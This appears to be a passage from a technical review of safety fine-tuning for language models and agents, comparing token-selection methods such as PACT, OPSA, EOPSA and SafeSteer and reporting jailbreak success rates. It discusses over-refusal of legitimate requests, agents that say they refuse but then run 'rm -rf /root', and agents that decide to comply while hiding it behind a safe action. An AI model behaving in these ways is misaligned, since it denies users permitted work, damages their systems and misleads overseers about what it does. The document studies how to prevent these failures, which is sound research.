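Wang and colleagues tested the list by changing the 50 tokens' scores while the model was writing. Adding 5 to each score, which multiplies a token's odds by about 148, lowered the attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 33.5% to 0.5%. Raising the scores of 50 random tokens instead gave a rate of 35.0%. The listed tokens can therefore cause refusals, but raising their scores this much might also make the model refuse harmless requests. Banning the listed tokens increased the attack success rate only to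 41.5%, so the model kept most of its safe behaviour without them.

During fine-tuning, PACT compares the model with the original safety-trained version, giving more weight to tokens with a higher d(v). Because the original version also reads the training text, a harmful opening such as "Sure, here is" makes it less likely to refuse, which weakens its safety signal. PACT therefore mixes in predictions that the original version makes from the response without the request, and gives them the most weight at the start of the response.

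The table shows how each part affected Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when the researchers fine-tuned it to classify news articles, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. The last three columns give attack success rates.

| Added term | Task accuracy | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.90% | 83.71% | 52.00% | 95.00% |
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 89.30% | 36.74% | 35.00% | 73.00% |
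| KL over safety tokens only | 88.50% | 25.88% | 28.00% | 69.00% |
| With token weights | 89.20% | 18.85% | 23.50% | 51.50% |
| With predictions made without the request | 88.70% | 6.71% | 5.50% | 10.50% |
| With those predictions fading after the opening | 89.10% | 5.75% | 9.00% | 13.50% |

Compared with applying the KL term uniformly, restricting it to the safety tokens lowered attack success from 36.74%, 35.00% and 73.00% to 25.88%, 28.00% and 69.00%. These gains are modest compared with those from the later steps. Hiding the harmful request from the original version of the model cut attack success on HarmBench by 41 points, while restricting the KL term cut it by 4. Restricting the term to 50 words also changes its size, so some of the benefit could come from a different balance between the two losses.

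The constraint was less useful with clean data. When the news dataset contained no harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning left attack success on HarmBench at 8.0%, about the same as before training. PACT lowered it to 6.0% but lowered task accuracy from 90.9% to 88.6%.

### Letting a model correct its own writing

Adding safety to a model takes a source of better predictions. On-policy self-distillation gets them from the same model. The model first responds to a harmful request in its own words. A frozen copy, which also has safety instructions in its prompt, then reads that response and predicts each next token. Training moves the model's predictions towards the copy's:

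$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\sum_t m_t\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{copy}}(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here x is the request, c the safety instructions, y the model's own response, and m_t the mask. "On-policy" means that the model being trained generates the training text, which avoids the usual drawback of teacher forcing.

OPSA, from Fu and colleagues, sets every m_t to 1, so the loss covers every token. On benign requests, the copy is instructed to be helpful instead, which discourages over-refusal. The corrections still vary in size. With the divergence above, the push on each possible next token equals the copy's probability minus the model's. If the copy gives a token a probability of 0.91 and the model gives it 0.90, the push is 0.01, but if the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, the push is 0.85. OPSA averages this divergence with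 its reverse, which still produces no correction where the copy and the model agree.

In a contradictory refusal, the copy would probably assign high probability to "I can't delete that directory, it is protected." If it then assigned a higher probability to `finish` than to `rm`, the correction would fall mainly on the action. In a compliant answer, the correction would start with the first words. OPSA could produce something like action-only correction in the first case and full correction in the second without a judge to choose between them, provided the copy assigns the higher probability to the right action.

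In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested OPSA on Qwen3-1.7B. It raised average safety over four benchmarks from 54.4% to 88.7%, compared with 79.5% for ThinkSafe, which trains on fixed, self-generated answers. But its over-refusal rate was also higher, at 10.6% compared with 2.6%.

### When the two copies disagree about style

OPSA would need no explicit selection if all the disagreement concerned safety, but safety instructions also change a model's tone and layout. Fu and colleagues found large corrections on compliance openers such as "Sure", and on "Title" and the asterisks that mark bold text. These formatting tokens may still matter for safety, since a model that writes a title has usually started to answer.

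Liu and colleagues measured the disagreement in more detail for their method, EOPSA. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the total divergence. Of these high-disagreement tokens, 71% fell into classes that the researchers consider irrelevant to safety, and this 71% accounted for about half of the high-disagreement tokens' divergence.

EOPSA selects positions by comparing the model's most likely next word with the copy's. Before training, GPT-4o sorts word pairs from held-out harmful requests into classes and builds a word list for each model family. During training, a program looks up each pair and keeps those in the pivot, intent and risk classes. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B, which started at 54.4% average safety, on each class alone.

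| Class | Model's likeliest word and the copy's | Tokens trained per response | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot | "The" and "But" | 0.33 | 78.0% |
| Intent | "make" and "check" | 0.45 | 89.3% |
| Risk | Either word is on a list that includes "illegal" and "refuse" | 1.14 | 83.9% |
| Function | Two grammatical words, such as "the" and "a" | 1.79 | 75.6% |
| Consistent | The same word with different probabilities | 115.17 | 79.3% |
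| Other | Any other pair | 7.13 | 79.1% |

Training on intent tokens alone worked almost as well as the full method, which reached 91.2%. But training on the supposedly neutral classes also made the model much safer, and two of them did slightly better than the pivot class. This may be because the loss compares the probabilities of many next words, so training at a position can make the model more cautious even when the two most likely words there are grammatical. The token counts also understate each token's influence, because EOPSA averages the loss within each response.

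The other part of EOPSA limits how much the model writes. The longer an unsafe response gets, the harder it is for the copy to make it safe. Liu and colleagues measure this by having the copy finish responses from various points and counting how many end safely. Training uses the longest of three lengths at which at least 75% of responses end safely. The limit started at 128 tokens and rose to 1,024 after 50 training steps.

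The table compares training on all tokens of responses up to 4,096 tokens long with the full method, on the same amount of data.

| Model | Safety, all tokens → EOPSA | Over-refusal, all tokens → EOPSA | Reasoning, all tokens → EOPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.5% → 91.2% | 6.8% → 6.2% | 60.5% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 94.2% → 98.1% | 4.0% → 6.2% | 73.9% → 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.6% → 96.1% | 5.4% → 14.6% | 66.1% → 66.7% |

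Selection accounts for much of the safety gain on Qwen3-1.7B, where it raised safety to 89.2% without the length limit. The gain on the DeepSeek model came with nearly three times as much over-refusal. A developer would need to know whether training had improved that model's detection of harmful requests or just made it refuse more often.

### Choosing 2% of the tokens

Liu and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing about 2% of the tokens, or two to three per response, in responses limited to 128 tokens. The table shows safety scores for Qwen3-1.7B and the average of two reasoning benchmarks.

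| Selection | HarmBench | WildChat | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Average safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.50% | 64.59% | 70.00% | 92.33% | 80.36% | 61.33% |
| Largest disagreement | 95.50% | 74.05% | 77.60% | 93.93% | 85.27% | 61.63% |
| EOPSA's word pairs | 99.50% | 81.35% | 87.20% | 92.01% | 90.02% | 62.77% |

EOPSA's selection scored 9.66 points higher on average safety than the random mask and 4.75 points higher than selecting the largest disagreements. It came last on StrongREJECT, but only by about six requests out of 313 from first place.

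The random mask achieved nearly three quarters of the improvement that EOPSA's selection brought over the untrained model. In a separate test with the same 128-token limit, training on every token gave 84.21%, slightly less than training only on the tokens with the largest disagreements. So most of the benefit came from the copy's corrections in general, while careful selection added a smaller but useful amount. The safety scores include no measure of variation between training runs, so the 4.75-point gap is less certain than the 9.66-point one.

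### Selecting words instead of positions

*SafeSteer* selects 50 vocabulary entries, as PACT does, but uses them to add safety. The researchers shift the activations of a copy of the model along its refusal direction, rather than giving the copy safety instructions. The copy then refuses nearly every request, including harmless ones.

They build the list by having this copy refuse 160 harmless instructions, eight times each. At each of the first few positions, one vote goes to each of the 200 entries whose probability the shift raised most relative to the original model. The 50 entries with the most votes form the list S. The list for Qwen2.5-7B was mostly "I", "Sorry" and similar openers when they used only the first word of each refusal, but it included "illegal", "unethical" and "harmful" when they used seven tokens.

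The model then responds to 100 harmful requests, and the loss at each position is

$$\sum_{v\in S}p_\theta(v)\log\frac{p_\theta(v)}{p_{\text{copy}}(v)}.$$

Because the sum leaves out the other words, each of its terms is lowest when the model's probability is about 37% of the copy's, whereas a full KL divergence is lowest when the two agree. If the copy gives "cannot" a probability of 0.90, the term is 0 when the model also gives it 0.90 and −0.33 when the model gives it 0.33. The loss therefore stops pushing the model towards refusal well before it matches the copy. This may limit the safety gains, but it may also help protect other abilities. When the researchers removed the effect by rescaling the probabilities within the list, attack success fell on three of four models, but general capability fell on all four, by up to 4.76 points.

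SafeSteer lowered average attack success from 4.59% to 1.48% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 3.75% to 3.54% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All four models refused fewer than 4% of harmless requests, so they mostly did not pick up the copy's habit of refusing them. On every model, training on the selected words gave better average scores in mathematics and coding than training on the whole vocabulary, by 0.4 to 3.9 points at the standard setting. That comparison didn't cover safety, so it supports selection only as a way to preserve abilities.

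In one variant of the method, selection failed badly. The researchers built the list from the original model's responses instead of the steered copy's refusals, and the entries chosen for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were mostly line breaks and other formatting. Training on them taught the model to insert empty paragraphs instead of refusing, and the success rate of attacks on JailbreakBench rose from 1% to 75%. The researchers attribute the failure to Llama's safety training, which mainly affects the first few words of a response. A developer who saw only a falling loss could easily have missed the problem. The published method avoids it by using the steered copy's refusals.

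### How a score can miss the harmful step

The same weakness affects the other methods to different degrees. Their scores measure something that usually accompanies safety, such as refusal wording or a difference between two models, and the harmful step may have neither. All the results above come from chat, where refusal words and safe behaviour usually go together, but they don't in a contradictory refusal.

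Suppose the text is "I can't delete that directory, it is protected." followed by `rm -rf /root`. The table shows what each method would probably do with the command.

| Method | What determines the selection | Probable treatment of the command |
|---|---|---|
| TOSS | The gap between a harm-trained and a task-trained model | Trains on it if only the task-trained model has seen shell commands |
| STAR and DSS | A guard model's rating of the text so far | Resists it if the guard model recognises the deletion as unsafe |
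| PACT | Words typical of refusals | Trains on it, while protecting the words of the refusal |
| OPSA | Any disagreement with the instructed copy | Corrects it if the copy prefers `finish` |
| SafeSteer | 50 words typical of refusals | Gives no direct correction unless `rm` or `finish` is on the list |
| EOPSA | Word pairs on a list | Masks it as "Other" unless the list covers `rm` or `finish` |

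PACT and SafeSteer could even make such outputs more common by strengthening the refusing sentence without changing the command. OPSA has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on a word list. For an agent, a developer could also select tokens only in the reasoning and message, and always supervise the action.

### Checking a mask by reading it

The quickest check is to list the most frequently selected tokens. If line breaks, commas or "I" dominate, the developer should find out why before training. This check would have exposed the faulty list for Llama in a minute. An odd-looking list is only a warning, though, because PACT's list also contains a comma and "or" and still helped.

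The developer should then read whole examples with the selected tokens marked. For the contradictory refusal, a mask built from refusal words might look like this, with the selected tokens in bold:

> **I** **can**'t delete that directory, it is protected. rm -rf /root

A reader can see at once that the mask covers the refusal and misses the command. Readers should mark the harmful step in each example before seeing which tokens the program chose, so that the mask doesn't influence their judgment. The sample should include examples with high scores, some near the cut-off and some where the program selected nothing.

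Counting how often the mask selects part of a harmful step can be misleading, because a random mask will sometimes do so too. If a step has five tokens, a mask that selects 10% of tokens at random will include at least one of them about 41% of the time, and a random 2% mask about 10% of the time. The developer should compare the real mask's rate with that of a random mask of the same size, and also count how many selected tokens are unrelated to the harm.

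For self-distillation, the printout should show the copy's preferred word beside the model's. A change from "The" to "But" may begin a refusal or just join two sentences, and the reader can tell which only from the surrounding text. If the copy also prefers `rm`, selecting different tokens won't correct the command, and correcting it requires a better copy or a written target.

A final test is to vary the harm and the wording separately. Replacing `/root` with a temporary folder that the user may delete should lower the command's score, while rewording the refusal should leave it about the same. If the score changes with the wording instead, the developer can supervise the whole sentence or command that contains the fault, or use full correction for that example.

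## Testing selective against uniform supervision

To find out whether training with a mask produces a better model, a developer has to train at least two models that differ only in the mask, then test both. Reading the mask can only confirm that it covers the right words. Many published comparisons change something besides the mask.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

| What to hold fixed | How it can change by accident |
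|---|---|
| Examples | The reviewer that writes the masks also rejects some examples |
| Context | One version's training prompts contain hints that the other's lack |
| Targets | The selective pipeline rewrites some of them |
| Training steps | A smaller dataset gives fewer steps per pass |
| Loss scale | Masking changes the divisor, and with it the balance against a retention term |

Three controls help identify the source of a gain from selective supervision. The first, the uniform baseline, trains on every token of every original example. The second drops the same examples as the selective method but masks no tokens in the rest. The third masks as many tokens as the selective method but chooses them at random, preferably in stretches of the same length, because a few long gaps may affect training differently from many short ones.

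Developers often leave out the random mask, although in EOPSA's tests it produced nearly three quarters of the safety improvement that careful selection did.

### Separating the examples from the mask

*ROSS*, the method that retrains a model on its own reviewed outputs, is a good example of such a test because it includes the first two controls.

The table sets the six-benchmark averages given earlier, from training on mathematics, code and instruction following together, beside a separate experiment on code alone.

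| Version | Six-benchmark average | LCB Gen (code) | OJBench (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.40% | 58.95% | 25.22% |
| All successful outputs, full supervision | 57.70% | 58.19% | 23.49% |
| Accepted outputs, full supervision | 58.49% | 59.14% | 26.94% |
| Accepted outputs, masked | 62.20% | 61.05% | 27.37% |

Each row changes one part of the method. Replaying everything lowered the six-benchmark average by 0.70 points. Filtering raised it by 0.79 and masking raised it by 3.71, so most of the improvement came with masking.

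On OJBench, the masked version scored 3.88 points higher than full supervision on all successful outputs. Filtering the examples accounted for 3.45 of those points, and masking added only 0.43. Without the third row, which shows the effect of filtering alone, a reader could easily credit the mask with the whole gain.

In the six-benchmark experiment, the reviewer reduced 42,558 examples to 31,228. With three passes over the data and 128 examples per step, that cuts training from about 1,000 steps to about 730. The 0.79 points in the filtering row could therefore come from better examples, less training, or both. The masking comparison doesn't have this problem, since both versions used the same 31,228 examples.

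*ROSS* has no random-mask control, so the cause of its largest gain from masking is unclear. That gain, 5.31 points, was on the instruction-following benchmark, even though the pipeline never masked the instruction-following examples. Full supervision on flawed mathematics and code may have damaged instruction following, and the mask may have prevented the damage. But *ROSS* also divides its loss by the number of supervised tokens. If the mask removed a fifth of all tokens, every remaining token would count 25% more, including those in the instruction-following examples, and this extra weight could also explain the gain. A random mask of the same size would add the same weight, so testing one could separate the two explanations.

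*ROSS* reports one result per version, with no repeated training runs, so another run might give a different gap between versions. Chance variation in testing should be small on its main mathematics benchmarks, where it sampled each problem 32 or 64 times.

Two further results in *ROSS* complicate the case for masking. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, replaying all successful runs raised the score from 64.20% to 65.20%, and the selective version reached 68.40%. The experiment didn't test filtering alone, so how much of the 3.2-point gap came from the mask is unknown. After training on mathematics alone, full replay beat the selective version by 0.4 to 2.2 points on all three benchmarks outside mathematics, a difference that testing only the trained skill would have missed.

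### Masks that did worse than full supervision

Selective supervision can also lower a model's score. In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to train other models. They collected records of 350 complete experiments in which an agent prepared data, trained a small model, evaluated it and tried again. They then fine-tuned GLM-5.3 on these records in four ways, keeping the full text as context and changing only the mask.

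One version masked every message with a failed tool call. Another kept only the steps most important for finishing the task. The version that Zheng and colleagues propose trained on a message only if every experimental choice linked to it, such as which data to use, passed a review. The review covered the analysis, the choice itself and how the agent carried it out.

In the test, each trained agent had ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a 4-billion-parameter model. The score was a weighted average of that model's results on six benchmarks.

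| Messages in the loss | Tokens kept | Score | Agent's choices judged sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (full supervision) | 100% | 45.61 | 87.25% |
| Those without a failed tool call | 89.15% | 45.12 | 91.65% |
| The most important steps | 76.63% | 43.21 | 90.16% |
| Those with only sound choices | 75.48% | 48.24 | 96.11% |

The untrained agent scored 36.56. Full supervision raised the score by about nine points, and the best version raised it by nearly twelve. Two of the three masks scored below full supervision. The last two masks kept almost the same share of tokens in the loss but scored 5.03 points apart, so that share can't explain the best result.

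All three masks improved the judged quality of the agent's choices, but only one improved the models that the agent trained (last column). A safety pipeline could likewise raise a judge's rating of the agent's reasoning without reducing the harm the agent does, so it matters which of the two is measured.

It is hard to say how much of this is chance. Zheng and colleagues report three runs per benchmark for the untrained agent, which scored 25.79, 37.03 and 52.57 on the writing benchmark. If the six benchmarks vary independently, this spread implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 points in the overall score. If the trained agents vary as much and were each run once, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. The 2.63-point gain over full supervision is only slightly larger than that, and the 0.49-point loss from masking tool failures is too small to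 distinguish from noise. The 5.03-point gap is more convincing. The best mask also beat full supervision on all six benchmarks, which is some further support, but the six scores come from the same trained agent and so aren't independent evidence.

### Masking mistaken steps in software agents

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi et al., 2026) tested whether a model can learn from failed attempts, which developers usually discard even though most of the steps may be reasonable. The researchers took 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs by a stronger software agent. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the steps without access to the run's outcome, and the pipeline masked the steps labelled harmful. The table shows how many SWE-bench Verified issues the trained model resolved, averaged over seven test runs.

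| Training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Successful runs only | 30.9% |
| All runs, full supervision | 28.5% |
| All runs, harmful steps masked in the failed ones | 32.2% |
| All runs, harmful steps masked in both kinds | 29.4% |

The second and third rows are the fair comparison because they use the same 10,000 runs. They differ by 3.7 points. The first and third rows differ by 1.3 points, but that difference reflects both the mask and 5,000 extra examples.

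Slinko and colleagues also repeated the training, which few of these studies do. Using only the failed runs, they trained three models without the mask, which averaged 28.5%, and two with it, which averaged 29.7%. From a statistical analysis, they estimated the gain at 1.1 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 1.8. The three unmasked models ranged from 27.7% to 29.1%, so repeating an identical training run can shift the result by more than the mask did.

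The last row of the table shows that extending the same mask to the successful runs lowered the score by 2.8 points. On 444 steps labelled by hand, the labelling model flagged only 28% of the harmful ones, and about 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. False alarms may well have been more common in successful runs, which contain fewer real mistakes. A mask can evidently be useful even when it misses most of the mistakes, but masking good steps seems to lower performance.

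*SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler rule. A program searched the terminal's output for error messages and masked the agent steps that caused them. Removing this mask lowered the share of issues resolved from 42.2% to 40.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 52.6% to 50.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. In training runs without the usual easy-to-hard ordering of tasks, removing the mask lowered the share by 2.4 and 3.0 percentage points, respectively.

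Two points on this benchmark equal ten issues, and Slinko and colleagues found that two test runs of the same model can differ by up to 4.8 points. Any one of the four comparisons could be due to chance, but all four differ in the same direction, which makes a real effect likely.

Masking errors helped here but not in *RSI-Prime*, and the two studies used different masking rules. Tao and colleagues kept errors that came from running tests or reproducing a bug, because a test that fails as expected is useful work. Zheng and colleagues' tool-failure rule masked the whole message whenever any call in it failed. A failed command isn't always a mistake, so this rule probably removed more good steps.

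### Why capability results don't settle the safety question

These four studies measure capability by counting solved problems, fixed software and better-trained models. None of them tests safety, such as whether a model declines a harmful request, stops before doing damage, or refuses legitimate work.

Another difference is that the successful masks mostly removed mistakes, so the model no longer learned to copy them. Action-only correction masks a refusal that is already correct, so any benefit would have to come from changing the model less or from giving more weight to the action.

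The closest evidence on masking acceptable text is discouraging. In *RSI-Prime*, training on only the most important steps gave lower scores than full supervision, and masking successful runs hurt the performance of Slinko and colleagues' model. But those masks removed steps that the agent still had to learn. A model that already refuses reliably in words has less to learn from another refusal, so correcting only its actions may not do the same harm.

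### Contrasting two actions at the same decision point

The most relevant safety test is in *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which trained agents that control a simulated household robot. The requests are harmless, but the robot can carry them out dangerously, for example by wiping a running electric fan with a wet paper towel. The robot should turn the fan off first and then wipe it.

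To build an example, the researchers let the agent act until the benchmark's safety rules detected a violation. GPT-4o identified the step responsible, if that wasn't already clear, and explained the problem. The simulator went back to that point, and the agent proposed a safer action with the explanation in its prompt. The researchers then removed the explanation so that the safe and unsafe actions formed a pair with identical context. After filtering, they had 475 pairs for training.

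The study compared four ways of training on similar amounts of data from the same agent. Imitation trains on the safe actions and the surrounding steps of correct runs, so it is the closest to uniform supervision. The other three use DPO on pairs of outputs. The table gives the share of tasks completed safely.

| Training | 32 test tasks | 147 tasks with an extra object in the room | 138 tasks with an unfamiliar target object |
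|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Imitation of safe runs | 21.9% | 34.7% | 43.4% |
| Safe run against unsafe run | 0.0% | 11.8% | 7.5% |
| Safe run against unsafe run, both completing the task | 0.0% | 9.7% | 6.3% |
| Safe action against unsafe action at the same point | 28.1% | 35.5% | 46.9% |

Comparing two actions at the same point worked far better than comparing whole runs, which barely worked. This fits Verma's advice to pair actions taken from the same state. The action-comparison version had first gone through supervised training, but this doesn't explain the gap, because without that training it still safely completed 25.0% of the 32 tasks, while neither whole-run version safely completed any.

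Its advantage over imitation is much less certain. The gap between 28.1% and 21.9% is only two of the 32 test tasks (nine against seven). The differences on the other two sets are about one task in 147 and five in 138. Lee and colleagues trained each version once and used the same 32 tasks to choose when to stop training. That choice greatly affected the result, as the best version's rate of safe completions fell from 28.1% after 30 steps to 16.1% after 50 and 3.4% after 150.

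Another of their tests shows why the context has to be the same in training and testing. When they left GPT-4o's explanation in the training prompts and removed it only for testing, the imitation model completed no tasks safely, compared with seven of 32 when they removed it before training. The model trained with the explanation completed more tasks overall, 71% against 59%, so someone who checked only task completion would have chosen the less safe model.

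*SafeBranch* supports focusing training on the point where the agent goes wrong. It doesn't show which tokens of a safe target to train on, because the successful method needs an unsafe action for comparison and changes the loss as well as the selection. It also contains no harmful requests, so it can't test whether a model that decides to comply needs full correction.

### The missing experiment

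Nobody appears to have tested three-way routing directly, and ReDiR's tests didn't vary the routes. In a simple experiment, a developer would collect, say, 100 states for each route, have people check every target and route label, and train four versions of the model on the same 300 targets.

| Version | Clean refusal | Contradictory refusal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full correction throughout | Whole target | Whole target | Whole target |
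| Action-only throughout | Action | Action | Action |
| Routed correction | Nothing | Action | Whole target |
| Random routes | Random | Random | Random |

The random version should use each route 100 times, like the routed version, but assign the routes by chance. Shuffling the routes among targets of similar length would keep the number of supervised tokens about equal. If the routed version did no better than the random version, the diagnosis would add nothing, and any gain over full correction would come from training on less text.

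Routed correction differs from full correction both in skipping the clean refusals and in masking part of the contradictory ones. A fifth version could skip the clean refusals and use full correction for everything else. Comparing it with the routed version would isolate the effect of action-only correction.

The existing evidence is thin but suggests some predictions. Action-only training throughout should do badly on requests that the model used to accept, because it leaves the unsafe decision in place. Full and routed correction may prevent about the same amount of harm. Any advantage of routing is more likely to be fewer unnecessary refusals or better performance on ordinary tasks.

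All versions should start from the same model and train on the same batches, in the same order, for the same number of steps. In the routed version, a clean refusal would stay in its batch and contribute zero loss. The loss should be averaged within each example and then divided by the full batch size, so that skipping one example doesn't increase the weight of the others. This makes the corrective loss smaller relative to the retention term in the routed version. A second set of runs should scale the corrective loss up to match full correction, to check whether the result depends on the balance between the two terms.

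In every version, the targets for contradictory refusals should keep the model's own refusal and replace only the wrong action. Otherwise, the experiment would partly measure the mismatch caused by teacher forcing.

### What to measure

A single safety score would hide most of the differences between these versions. The test needs at least five measures.

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Harmful completions | Harmful tasks in which the damage actually happens |
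| Valid safe stops | Harmful tasks that the agent deliberately ends before any damage |
| Over-refusal | Legitimate requests that the agent declines |
| Task success | Legitimate tasks that the agent completes |
| Hidden unsafe decisions | Harmful tasks in which the agent decides to comply but takes a safe action |

The rates of harmful completions and valid safe stops don't add up to 100%, because an agent can also crash or run out of time. Safe stops also save time. Dai and colleagues report that ReDiR cut the running time of harmful tasks by up to 89%, but that figure doesn't measure how well the agent does legitimate work. Evaluations also need to measure task success, since training on text refusals left some models unable to make benign tool calls at all.

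Hidden unsafe decisions matter most for action-only correction. Suppose two versions of an agent each cause harm in 20 of 400 tasks. The first also decides to comply in 60 other tasks but then calls `finish`, while the second does this in five. Both have an attack success rate of 5%, but the first depends much more on the learned habit of stopping.

A judge can look for these cases by reading the reasoning with the action removed, so that a safe action doesn't influence the label. The developer can also change the tools, for example by adding a file-manager function that deletes directories. A model version that fails more often after such a change has probably learned about one action rather than the decision behind it.

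### How many tasks and training runs

In ReDiR's tests of its settings, no attacks succeeded against the chosen version in 30 harmful tasks. That sounds like a perfect score, but 30 tasks can't rule out a substantial failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit after zero successes is

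$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.025^{1/n}.$$

With no successes in 30 tasks, the upper end of the two-sided interval is about 11.6%. The one-sided limit used for the audits earlier is lower, at 9.5%. If there are still no successes, the upper end of the two-sided interval falls to 5% with 72 tasks and to 1% with 368.

Comparing two versions takes more tasks than checking one. If both versions are tested on the same 30 tasks and one has no harmful completions, the other needs at least six for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a standard two-sided test. With five, p is 0.06. So 30 tasks can reveal a difference between 0% and 20%, but not between 0% and 10%.

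The table shows roughly how many harmful tasks each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, if each version is tested on a different set of tasks.

| Harmful completions in the two versions | Tasks per version |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 6% and 3% | 750 |

Testing both versions on the same tasks can reduce the number needed. To distinguish a 10% failure rate from a 5% one, about 150 tasks would be enough if the better version failed only on tasks that the worse one also failed. If the failures were unrelated, the developer would still need about 430. The over-refusal test needs a similar number of benign tasks, since a rise in refusals from 5% to 10% is just as hard to detect.

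Adding more tasks doesn't reduce the random variation between training runs. If the scores from repeated runs of one version have a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Five runs of each version would then usually be enough to show a five-point advantage, but not a two-point one.

Training each of the four versions five times produces 20 models. With a small encoder like ReDiR's, training should take fairly little compute, and most of the compute would go to testing. Testing each model on 430 harmful and 430 benign tasks requires 17,200 agent runs in total.
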